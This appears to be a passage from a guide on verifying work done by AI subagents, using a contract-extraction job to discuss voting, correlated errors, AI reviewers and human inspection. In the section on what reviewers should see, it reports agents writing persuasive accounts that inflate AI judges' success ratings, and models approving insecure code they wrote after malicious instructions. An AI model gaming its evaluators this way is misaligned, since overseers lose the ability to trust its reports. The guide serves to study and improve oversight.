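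For example, someone at the company could read one randomly chosen contract from each batch before the job starts and store the 50 answers elsewhere. At ten minutes each, this takes just over eight hours. If a subagent has misread its brief and got all 20 rows wrong, comparing its batch with the hidden answer will reveal the mistake. Scattered errors are much harder to catch this way. At an error rate of 2%, only one of the 50 checked rows would be wrong on average, and the other 19 errors would be among the 950 contracts for which nobody has an answer.

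## Running the same task several times and comparing answers

When nobody has the right answers, the orchestrator can have several subagents read the same contract and compare their answers. Suppose three subagents read each of the 1,000 contracts separately, and the orchestrator records any answer that at least two of them give. Subagent 12 calculated a renewal date from the signing date, and its row passed every earlier check. If the other two subagents calculate the date from the Effective Date, the orchestrator records their answer instead.

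If each reading has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two of the three are wrong is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12%. The table would have about 1.2 wrong records instead of 20. The true figure would be a little lower, because two wrong readings may give different answers, and the lack of a majority then shows the orchestrator that the row needs another look.

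A third reading can change the result only where the first two disagree. They would disagree on about 39 contracts, so the job needs about 2,040 readings instead of 3,000.

The orchestrator should compare the reports row by row, not as wholes. A report of 20 rows has a 67% chance of being completely correct. In about 13 of the 50 batches, fewer than two of the three reports would be completely correct, so a majority vote on whole reports could not select a correct one. In most of those batches, the majority answer would still be correct on every row.

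### Mistakes that every copy makes

Copies of one model reading the same page may not make independent errors. Suppose every copy misreads the same 10 of 1,000 contracts in the same way, perhaps because the signing date is in large type on the cover page and the Effective Date is defined in a schedule at the back. Each copy also makes independent errors on an average of 10 of the other 990 contracts, so the total error rate for a single reading is 2%.

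| Readings per contract | Wrong records if all errors are independent | Wrong records if every copy misreads 10 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 10.0 |

Extra votes remove the independent errors but not the ten shared ones. They also make those ten rows look reliable, because every reading agrees. With three readings per contract, about 30 rows would show some disagreement, but none of the ten would.

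Voting helps only when the right answer is also the most likely one. If each copy has a 60% chance of making the same mistake on a difficult contract, a majority of three will be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a single reading.

### A million steps without an error

Under favourable conditions, voting can keep a very long chain of steps free of errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single models usually failed beyond five or six discs.

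The system repeats the same procedure for every move:

1. An agent receives the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. It returns one move and the position that results.
2. Software discards the response if it is too long or breaks the required format, and requests a new one. It doesn't try to repair the old one.
3. More agents answer the same step until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.
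4. The winning position goes to the agents that handle the next step.

The chance of success depends on *p*, the probability that a single answer is right. Meyerson and colleagues assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to one rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead, then swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead, and its probability is ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k* times that of the original. This ratio is the same for every such sequence, so the right answer wins the step with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For *s* steps with independent errors, the chance of getting every one right is:

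(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

With *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 steps. The puzzle has slightly more steps than that, so the chance of a perfect solution is only about 34%. With *k* = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million steps, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to 99%. The average number of answers per step rises only from about 3.1 to 4.1. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer jobs need only a few more answers per step.

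For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They had first estimated its error rate on a sample of steps and calculated that *k* = 3 would give at least a 95% chance of success. The formula gives that chance only if the error rate is below about 0.36% per step. The system solved the whole puzzle without an error. Most steps needed only three valid votes, though one took 18 rounds.

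Several features of the puzzle made this possible. Every prompt included the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny and depended only on the current position and the previous move. Software could tell whether two answers agreed by checking for an exact match. The researchers also knew the right answer to every step, so they could measure the error rate before paying for millions of calls. They acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test execution over many steps, not find a new solution.

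The contracts job has some of these features. Each contract is a small, separate task, and dates and numbers can match exactly if the brief specifies the format. But the contracts differ far more in difficulty than moves in a puzzle do, and the company doesn't know the error rate in advance.

Some errors coincided even in the puzzle. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But on the full puzzle, the researchers found that the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The excess was largest when they accepted long responses and repaired malformed ones. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. Discarding the suspect responses removed some of the shared errors, and voting corrected the rest.

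An orchestrator can apply this rule too. If a subagent returns a garbled row for one contract, rereading the contract from scratch is safer than guessing what the row was supposed to say.

### Separately written programs fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. The method assumes that independent teams make independent errors, an assumption John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it with AI agents.

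Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it ran on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their errors were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

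Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to five coding-agent products running a total of 23 models, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent.

Most of the faulty programs got the same geometry problem wrong. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using another programming language did not prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs that were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

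Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. This comparison overstates the benefit, because one very bad program failed 10,469 times, more than half of the single-program total. Without it, the single-program average would be about 173. Voting also raised the share with no failures from 56% of programs to 68% of groups. All 11 programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the first tests also got through the million inputs without failing, so picking the right agent would have worked better than voting among three random programs.

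### How much of the benefit survives

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of voting. They had 12 models write programs for 224 competition-style problems, using five languages and three kinds of prompt. After removing programs that failed three basic tests, they simulated votes among three or five of the rest. They then divided the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent errors would have allowed.

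Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the possible improvement, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, groups of three achieved only 27% and groups of five only 24%. Groups that included different models achieved 44% at either size. If three readings of the contracts achieved the same shares, about 15 wrong records would remain with one model and 12 with different models, compared with 1.2 if their errors were independent. These counts are illustrations, since reading a contract is a different task from writing a program.

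Changing the prompt made little difference. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and others for unconventional solutions, but mixing them raised the share only from 41% to 44% for groups of three. This casts some doubt on Meyerson and colleagues' suggestion that rewording a prompt might reduce shared errors, although they meant paraphrases of the same instruction, which Nogueira and colleagues did not test.

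The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, so a vote is less likely to catch errors in those cases. When the researchers read faulty programs for 15 of the problems, different symptoms often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

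A wrong answer wins a vote among three only if two readings of the same contract give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both answer a question wrongly choose the same wrong option. They used existing results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On one, with 71 models, such pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

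Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, but the pattern gives no reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes. In the contracts job, few of the thousands of possible wrong dates are plausible, so two subagents that miss the Effective Date will probably both add the term to the signing date.

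### The claim of 3.4 errors per million

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) claims much larger gains from voting. Its system divides a job into small actions and has five inexpensive models answer each one. It groups answers with similar meanings and takes the largest group, adding agents, up to 13, if the vote is close. The paper reports that this cut errors from 5% to 3.4 per million actions in work on financial documents, customer support and contracts. The lower rate is the target of Six Sigma, a quality method from manufacturing.

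The paper's appendix calculates its error rates with the formula for independent errors rather than by counting mistakes, and the paper doesn't state how many actions the researchers tested. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is as low as 3.4 per million, they would need about 880,000 actions without an error.

The formula doesn't support the figure either. With 13 agents and a 5% error rate, it gives about 1.0 errors per million actions. But the system starts with five agents, and at least four of the five will be wrong in about 30 of every million actions. If those agents agree on the wrong answer, the system accepts it without adding more agents, because the vote isn't close.

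Correlation makes a much larger difference. Patel and colleagues write ρ for the correlation between two agents' errors and derive an upper limit for the system's error rate:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate with independent errors) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

The paper reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different companies. With a 5% error rate per agent, the paper's own limit works out to about 4,000 errors per million. That is a twelvefold improvement on a single agent, but more than a thousand times the headline figure.

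The paper nevertheless concludes that 11 agents could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because the formula the paper uses gives 1 − ρ instead of the correlation ρ. By the limit above, 11 agents would miss the target even with no correlation, and 13 would be guaranteed to meet it only if the correlation were below about 0.00005.

The close votes may be more useful than the claimed error rate. In one of the paper's cases, agents split three to two on whether a reported security problem was of critical or high severity, and the split prompted a person to review it. An orchestrator can use disagreement this way without assuming that the agents are independent, as long as it doesn't treat agreement as proof.

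### Comparing versions to find gaps in the instructions

Answers can also disagree because the instructions are unclear, in which case a vote is the wrong response. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes using Claude to build five versions of a drawing application, each for a different software platform, from one specification of about 23,000 lines. He ran the same test scenarios in each version, and when two versions behaved differently, he checked whether the specification allowed both behaviors.

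In one case, he dragged a colour's saturation down to zero, which turns any colour grey, and then back up. Two versions restored the original colour, but two others reset the hue and produced red. The specification didn't cover this case, so each version followed a reasonable reading of it.

A similar fault appeared in the settings for printing inks. When black reached 100%, three of the four main versions erased the values for the other inks, and the fourth kept them. A majority vote would have led to erasing them, but Hickey decided that the application should keep them so that a user who reduced the black would get the earlier colour back.

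By his account, most gaps in the specification became apparent as soon as there was a second version to compare with the first. The third exposed some subtler ones, and later versions mainly confirmed that earlier corrections had worked. He thinks three or four versions would have provided most of the benefit.

This is one developer's experience, with no comparison project and no count of the faults that escaped. Manual testing took the largest share of his remaining time and grew with every version. The five versions also shared a specification and much of their interpreting code, and the same family of models wrote them, so a mistake from any of these sources could appear in all five, and comparing them would not reveal it.

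The purchasing manager's brief had a gap of this kind. It asked for notice in "days", and 30% of subagents counted working days. A majority vote over three readings of each contract would still leave about 216 of the 1,000 rows in working days, down from 300. But if the orchestrator has two subagents read each of six trial batches, there is a 96% chance that at least one pair will use different units, which would reveal the gap before the main run.

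### When to pay for another reading

Repeating a task is worthwhile when errors are mostly random, the answers are easy to compare, and the harm from a mistake outweighs the expense of another reading. A second reading of the whole contracts folder uses about 3 million more tokens, plus a small number for the contracts that need a third. If the subagents keep misreading the same template, the company would do better to correct the brief.

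The lawyers' register of 150 renewal dates can help distinguish independent errors from shared ones. The orchestrator could have two subagents read each of those contracts separately, then count the contracts that both get wrong. If each subagent independently misreads 2% of contracts, there is only about a 6% chance that both will get even one of the same contracts wrong. If there is a 1% chance that a contract is one every copy misreads, the chance is about 78%. A single shared error is therefore a good reason to investigate, once someone has checked that the register is right.

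A different model is worth trying when the shared errors come from the first model's tendencies. It won't help if the brief is ambiguous or the contract is missing a page. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. In the leaderboard study, Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

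The other models also have to be accurate enough. Suppose the orchestrator adds two weaker models to one that is wrong 2% of the time. Even if all three err independently, the majority answer will be wrong more often than the first model's once each weaker model's error rate exceeds 12.5%. If the errors are correlated, the limit depends on where they overlap.

It therefore makes sense to test the best single model before paying for a vote. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, no combination did better than the strongest model alone, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. It solved 98% of the problems for which its programs had passed the basic tests, while the best mixed pair of models reached 97%. The study did not include the largest models, so a company using those would need its own comparison.

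### When there is no single matching answer

Three subagents could write good summaries of the same supplier relationship without sharing a sentence, but the orchestrator can still compare the facts in them. If it asks each subagent to list the renewal date, notice period and yearly cost separately from the prose, software can compare those entries directly.

Matching by meaning is riskier. Patel and colleagues' system turns each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and groups answers with similar embeddings, so "$5M" and "$5,000,000" count as one answer. But a loose similarity threshold could also group "the notice period is 60 days" with "the notice period is 90 days", so software should extract and compare the numbers in the answers first. Meyerson and colleagues required exact matches and left inexact ones for future work, noting that the matching process can itself fail.

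A majority vote is also a poor way to combine lists of findings. Suppose three subagents look for unusual liability clauses in a contract, and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing any particular one. Keeping only the clauses that at least two report would catch 65% of the unusual clauses. Keeping every reported clause would catch 94%, but it would also keep every false alarm, so the orchestrator should have a fresh subagent check each reported clause against the contract.

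Other questions have several defensible answers, such as whether to renegotiate with a supplier or replace it. A vote would pick the most common recommendation, which may just be the one the model tends to give. The orchestrator can instead ask for two or three separate recommendations, each with its assumptions and evidence. If one assumes a new supplier could start within a month and another assumes six months, someone can check which is right before the purchasing manager decides.

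## Using AI reviewers

When separate answers to the same question disagree, the orchestrator still has to find out which is right. It can also ask a second agent to look for mistakes in one agent's answer. In the contracts job, the reviewer receives a contract, the brief and subagent 12's row. It works out the renewal date from the contract and compares it with the one in the row. It then returns a verdict, its reason and the contract wording that supports the verdict.

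Reviewing every row takes about as much reading as running the job again. But a review also works for summaries and program code, where comparing two sets of answers works poorly because two good versions rarely match. The reviewer does see the answer it is checking, which may bias it toward agreeing.

### Errors caught and false alarms

Suppose an AI reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% checks 1,000 rows, 20 of which are wrong. It catches 16 of the wrong rows, misses 4 and flags 49 correct ones, so only 16 of its 65 flags are right.

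A second reviewer with the same rates can read the rows that passed. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second catches an average of 80% of the four remaining errors, leaving 0.8. But reviewers' errors can be correlated, just as subagents' can. If neither reviewer can detect two of the four errors, perhaps because an appendix is missing from the folder, an average of 2.4 errors remain.

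The second reviewer could instead check only the 65 flagged rows to weed out false alarms, but it would also dismiss some of the real errors.

| Arrangement | Errors that escape | Correct rows flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Second reviewer reads the rows that passed | 0.8 | 96 | 17% |
| The same, with two errors invisible to both | 2.4 | 96 | 16% |
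| Second reviewer checks only the flagged rows | 7.2 | 2.5 | 84% |

The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rereading a flagged contract takes a few minutes, while a missed cancellation deadline could commit the company to another three years. The purchasing manager should therefore accept a fair number of false alarms, at least until there are so many that nobody checks them carefully.

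### How much reviewers find

Anthropic uses a team of AI reviewers on nearly every change to its own code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, the agents search for bugs in parallel, verify what they find and rank it by severity. The share of changes that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

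These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the changes contained. If the agents report 100 real bugs, the share marked incorrect is the same whether they missed 10 others or 900. The 1% is the share of findings marked incorrect, not the share of correct code that was flagged, so it isn't a false alarm rate either. It could also be too low, because an engineer may ignore a bad finding without marking it.

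To measure how many bugs a reviewer detects, researchers need changes with known bugs. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced fixed bugs in open-source projects back to the changes that introduced them. They gave 174 of these changes to nine review systems. The best systems found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although the AI judges in the study rated 78% of its comments as useful on average. A team couldn't tell from the quality of its comments how many bugs it missed.

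The best systems did better on serious bugs, finding 46% to 49% of them. The other eight systems used fairly simple setups that couldn't run code or use tools, so a full coding agent might find more.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned each of a set of problems raised by human reviewers into a test. A coding agent revised the code according to an AI review, and the review succeeded if the revised code passed the test. Four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together succeeded on about 40% of the tasks. The tools often commented on other aspects of the code but got no credit for this, so the figure measures overlap with human reviewers more than the share of all bugs found.

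*OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports both precision, the share of comments that match a known issue, and recall, which is another name for the detection rate.

| Review system | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max | 7–8% | 23–29% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 13% |
| Codex | 28% | 5% |
| The researchers' own tool | 25–38% | 12–20% |

The researchers compared their own tool with its competitors, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The trade-off between the two measures is more believable. The systems that found the most issues also made more than ten unmatched comments for every matched one, though some of the unmatched comments may have been valid points missing from the answer key.

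AI reviewers detect a much larger share of faults when they have a small item to review and a full specification. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in code, each pair consisting of a correct version and a faulty one. The models saw the specification and one version at a time, and had to decide whether that version was correct. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they wrongly rejected anywhere from 1.8% to 58.8% of the correct ones.

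The contracts job is more like this task than like reviewing a large code change, because each row makes two specific claims about one document. Some of Mahmud's error rates would have the following effects on the 1,000 rows.

| Model | Wrong rows caught (of 20) | Correct rows flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 19.3 | 18 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 129 | 13% |
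| GPT-5.4 | 19.3 | 283 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6 | 576 | 3% |

These are only illustrations, because contracts aren't hardware designs, and half of Mahmud's designs were faulty, compared with 2% of the rows. Still, a company that looked only at detection would consider the four models almost equal, and if it chose GPT-4.1, it would recheck more than half the table.

An AI reviewer is also the wrong tool for errors that a fixed rule can catch. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) reports that a general AI reviewer found 11 of 27 planted defects, while a set of software rules found all 27. The rules covered those types of defect, so their perfect score is expected. The reviewer mostly missed defects in style conventions (1 of 9 found) and generated code (1 of 5), which a reader of the text largely can't see. The orchestrator should run its software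 checks first and use the reviewer for questions such as which of two dates is the Effective Date.

### The same model or a different one

A second model might notice what the first one overlooks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including program code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%).

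The improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another company, did no better than a fresh session of the model that had written the work.

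The two reviewers in the mixed pair also missed many of the same errors. One found 56 errors and the other found 64. Together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96.

Song is the study's only author, and software matched the findings to the planted errors without a manual check. The same-model reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, and the main comparison uses the first. The study is therefore a reasonable basis for trying a strong second model, but the 14-point gain may not hold elsewhere.

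Another reason to change models is that some prefer their own family's style, though the evidence is mixed. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that every multimodal model tested favoured its own outputs. Nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models also showed a preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured their own families by 3.8% and 2.6%, while the Qwen judge marked its own family down by 2.8%. Such preferences are hard to separate from real differences in quality, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses, since a judge may favour its own family's answer when that answer is better.

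A renewal date has no style, so this bias should matter less for the contracts table than for its covering summary.

### What the reviewer should see

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to resume subagent 12 and ask it to check its own rows. The researchers had ten models rate code and other actions, either in a new session or in the conversation where the model had produced them. Models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct in the original conversation. In one test, where models had written insecure code after reading malicious instructions, they were five times as likely to approve it in the original conversation as in a new session.

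The leniency was greatest for bad work. In a new session, the model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated code it had written earlier in the conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in a single response. Telling the model in a new session that it had written the code made little difference. A fresh subagent of the same model therefore avoids most of this problem.

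Song's results are less clear. A fresh session scored only slightly higher than the original one on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the difference was not statistically significant. Song asked for a list of errors rather than a rating, and the fresh session didn't see the original request, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

A confident account of the work can also sway a reviewer. In *Gaming the Judge* (2026), an agent wrote its reasoning to make its work look successful, and two AI judges credited it with success rates 20 and 23 percentage points above the true ones. Ordinary reports seem less harmful. In a randomised test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), three judges saw code from 21 agent setups on 100 software problems, either alone or with the agent's closing message. The message raised each judge's acceptance rate for wrong code by at most 0.4 percentage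 points, which could be chance.

The danger therefore comes mainly from reports written to persuade, which agents that seek apparent success may write without being told to. In the contracts job, the reviewer doesn't need subagent 12's account of its work, but it does need the brief, because only the brief specifies that the table should use calendar days.

An AI reviewer's scores can also depend on who it is told wrote the work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), labelling identical research proposals as the judge's own work or as another's changed their scores, while the true source had no significant effect. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found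 that the direction and size of the effect depend on both the judge and the document, so no standard correction can remove it. The orchestrator can avoid the problem by leaving the model's name out of the file and the review request.

The order of the reviewer's answer also affects its accuracy. Mahmud first asked for a verdict followed by a reason. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict resolved all 15 contradictions and raised the accuracy of three weaker models by 11 to 16 percentage points. Just moving the reason ahead of the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 points, and asking for careful reasoning after the verdict did not raise it. The review form in the contracts job should therefore ask for the relevant wording, then the calculation, then the verdict.

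### Several reviewers, and a check on what they find

Repeated verdicts from the same model add little. When Mahmud collected five verdicts from one model on each design, all five agreed on 93% to 94% of the items, and a majority vote never improved accuracy. Asking a reviewer to look again for missed problems worked better in Pereira and colleagues' study, raising GPT-5-mini's detection rate from 23% to 34% and GPT-5.2's from 29% to 33%, though the second gain could be due to chance.

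Each specialist reviewer looks for one kind of problem. One could check the Effective Date while another looks for amendments that change the notice period. This makes sense if a general reviewer tends to stop after finding its first problem, but every specialist also adds false alarms. If five specialists each flag 5% of correct rows independently, together they flag 23%, or about 222 rows. To keep the total near 5%, each would need a false alarm rate of about 1%.

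Evidence on these arrangements is mostly anecdotal. The software developer Lawson, in *Using AI to write better code more slowly*, describes having Claude, Codex and Cursor Bugbot review each change separately. A main agent then investigates their findings and rules out false alarms. He tells it not to start its own research until all three have reported, so that the first result doesn't influence it. In his experience, false alarms are close to zero, but he hasn't published a count. One of his readers runs five to seven reviews in parallel, each looking for a different kind of problem, which Lawson says he hasn't tried.

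For the contracts job, one general reviewer is a sensible start. Both answers come from the same few pages, so assigning each to a separate reviewer would double the reading. A specialist is worth adding for a problem that the general reviewer has been shown to miss.

Whoever verifies a finding should check it against the evidence rather than judge whether it sounds right. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

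A correct verdict can also come with a wrong explanation. In Mahmud's study, Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41%. An agent that relied on these explanations to repair the designs would often change parts that weren't faulty.

The orchestrator also has to receive the evidence. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that checking before acting helps only when the software returns enough evidence to the orchestrator. To settle a dispute between two agents, the orchestrator needs a statement it can look up, such as "The cover page gives the Effective Date as 1 January 2024", rather than just "Row 7 is wrong".

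### Whether the reviewer may make changes

A reviewer that can edit the table will also act on its false alarms. Suppose it corrects all 16 errors it detects but puts wrong values in the 49 correct rows it flags. The table would then have 53 wrong rows instead of 20, including the four errors the reviewer missed. With a detection rate of 80%, this reviewer improves the table only if its false alarm rate is below about 1.6%.

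*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 116 programming problems. The reviewer saw the problem and a draft solution, and had to return a final version without running the code. Hidden tests then showed which drafts it had fixed and which it had broken.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
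| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

When the first draft was already good, the reviewer had few errors to fix and many chances to introduce new ones. The same risk applies to the contracts table, where 98% of the rows are correct. A review also may not be the best use of the money, since Claude Opus 4.7 working alone did about as well as the best pair at roughly half the cost per problem.

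It is safer for the reviewer to report problems and someone else to fix them. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual page for its review tool, describes a process that works this way. The tool attaches each finding to a line of code with a severity rating, and the code's author makes the fix. A human still decides whether to approve the change.

In the contracts job, the orchestrator could give each disputed contract to a third subagent, along with both proposed dates in random order, without saying which came from the reviewer. The subagent can choose either date or reject both, but must quote the wording that settles it. If it can't, the row becomes "unresolved". With 65 flags, this takes about 195,000 tokens of reading, or 6.5% of the original job.

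### Planting errors to measure a reviewer

The 80% and 5% in these examples are rates the company has to measure on its own contracts, by giving the reviewer some rows whose status it already knows. The lawyers' register of 150 renewal dates can supply these rows once someone has checked the dates against the contracts.

1. Write correct rows for the 150 contracts and put a realistic error in 50 of them.
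2. Run the software checks, and replace any planted error that they catch.
3. Mix the 150 rows with ordinary ones, so that nothing marks them as a test.
4. Count how many of the 50 errors the reviewer flags, and how many of the 100 correct rows.
5. Remove the altered rows before anyone merges the table.

If the reviewer flags 40 of the 50 errors, its estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. Planting 200 errors would narrow the interval to about 74% to 85%. If it flags five of the 100 correct rows, its false alarm rate is probably between 2% and 11%, which would mean 21 to 110 false alarms in the full table.

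The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many errors remain. If the reviewer finds 16 real errors in the table and catches 80% of errors, the table had about 20 to begin with and about four remain. Allowing for the uncertainty in the detection rate alone, between two and eight remain.

This estimate assumes real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, which Mahmud's study gives reason to doubt. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which software created by changing a single element, such as an operator. Mahmud suggests that real faults are harder to see because the code around them was written to look right. If the reviewer missed real errors in the contracts three times as often as planted ones, it would have caught only 40% of them, and 24 would have escaped instead of four.

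The best planted errors are therefore copies of mistakes that subagents have made. Good examples are Subagent 12's row and a notice period taken from a contract's main clause when an appendix changes that period. A trial run will supply more.

The company should repeat the test when it changes the reviewer's model, even if the new model is larger, because a larger model is not necessarily better. In Mahmud's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4% of correct designs, compared with 1.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Advice on how to instruct reviewers can also go out of date. The first version of *CR-Bench* (2026) warned that asking a reviewer to look again found more bugs but produced more noise. In the second version, which used a different set of models, asking again also raised the share of useful comments.

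Switching the subagents to a new model is also a reason to retest the reviewer, even if the reviewer stays the same, because the new subagents may make mistakes that the reviewer is worse at spotting. Each test requires reading 150 contracts, or about 450,000 tokens, which is 15% of a full review.

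## Deciding what people should inspect

At ten minutes per contract, a person needs 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check all 1,000. The subagents can fill in the table in an afternoon. If the purchasing manager can spare two days, she can check about 100 contracts, and she has to decide which ones.

Software companies already have this problem on a larger scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer announced a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

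The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. AI reviewers took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
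| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that people had a fixed amount of time for careful review, although someone can read a change closely and have nothing to add. The median length of a change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, because reversals and quick fixes miss many defects and don't show whether code is hard to maintain. The review figures are also trends with no comparison group. Developers chose when to start using AI, so some of the increase in output may have other causes. The researchers' main estimate is that AI itself multiplied output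 by 1.46, and they are more confident that it raised output than about how much. They studied one company that did not limit spending on AI tools, and they regard the gain as an upper bound for the industry.

Public projects show a similar shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in a GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing in the rest. When people do review AI-generated code, they may put in at least as much effort as they do with human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when the code was AI-generated.

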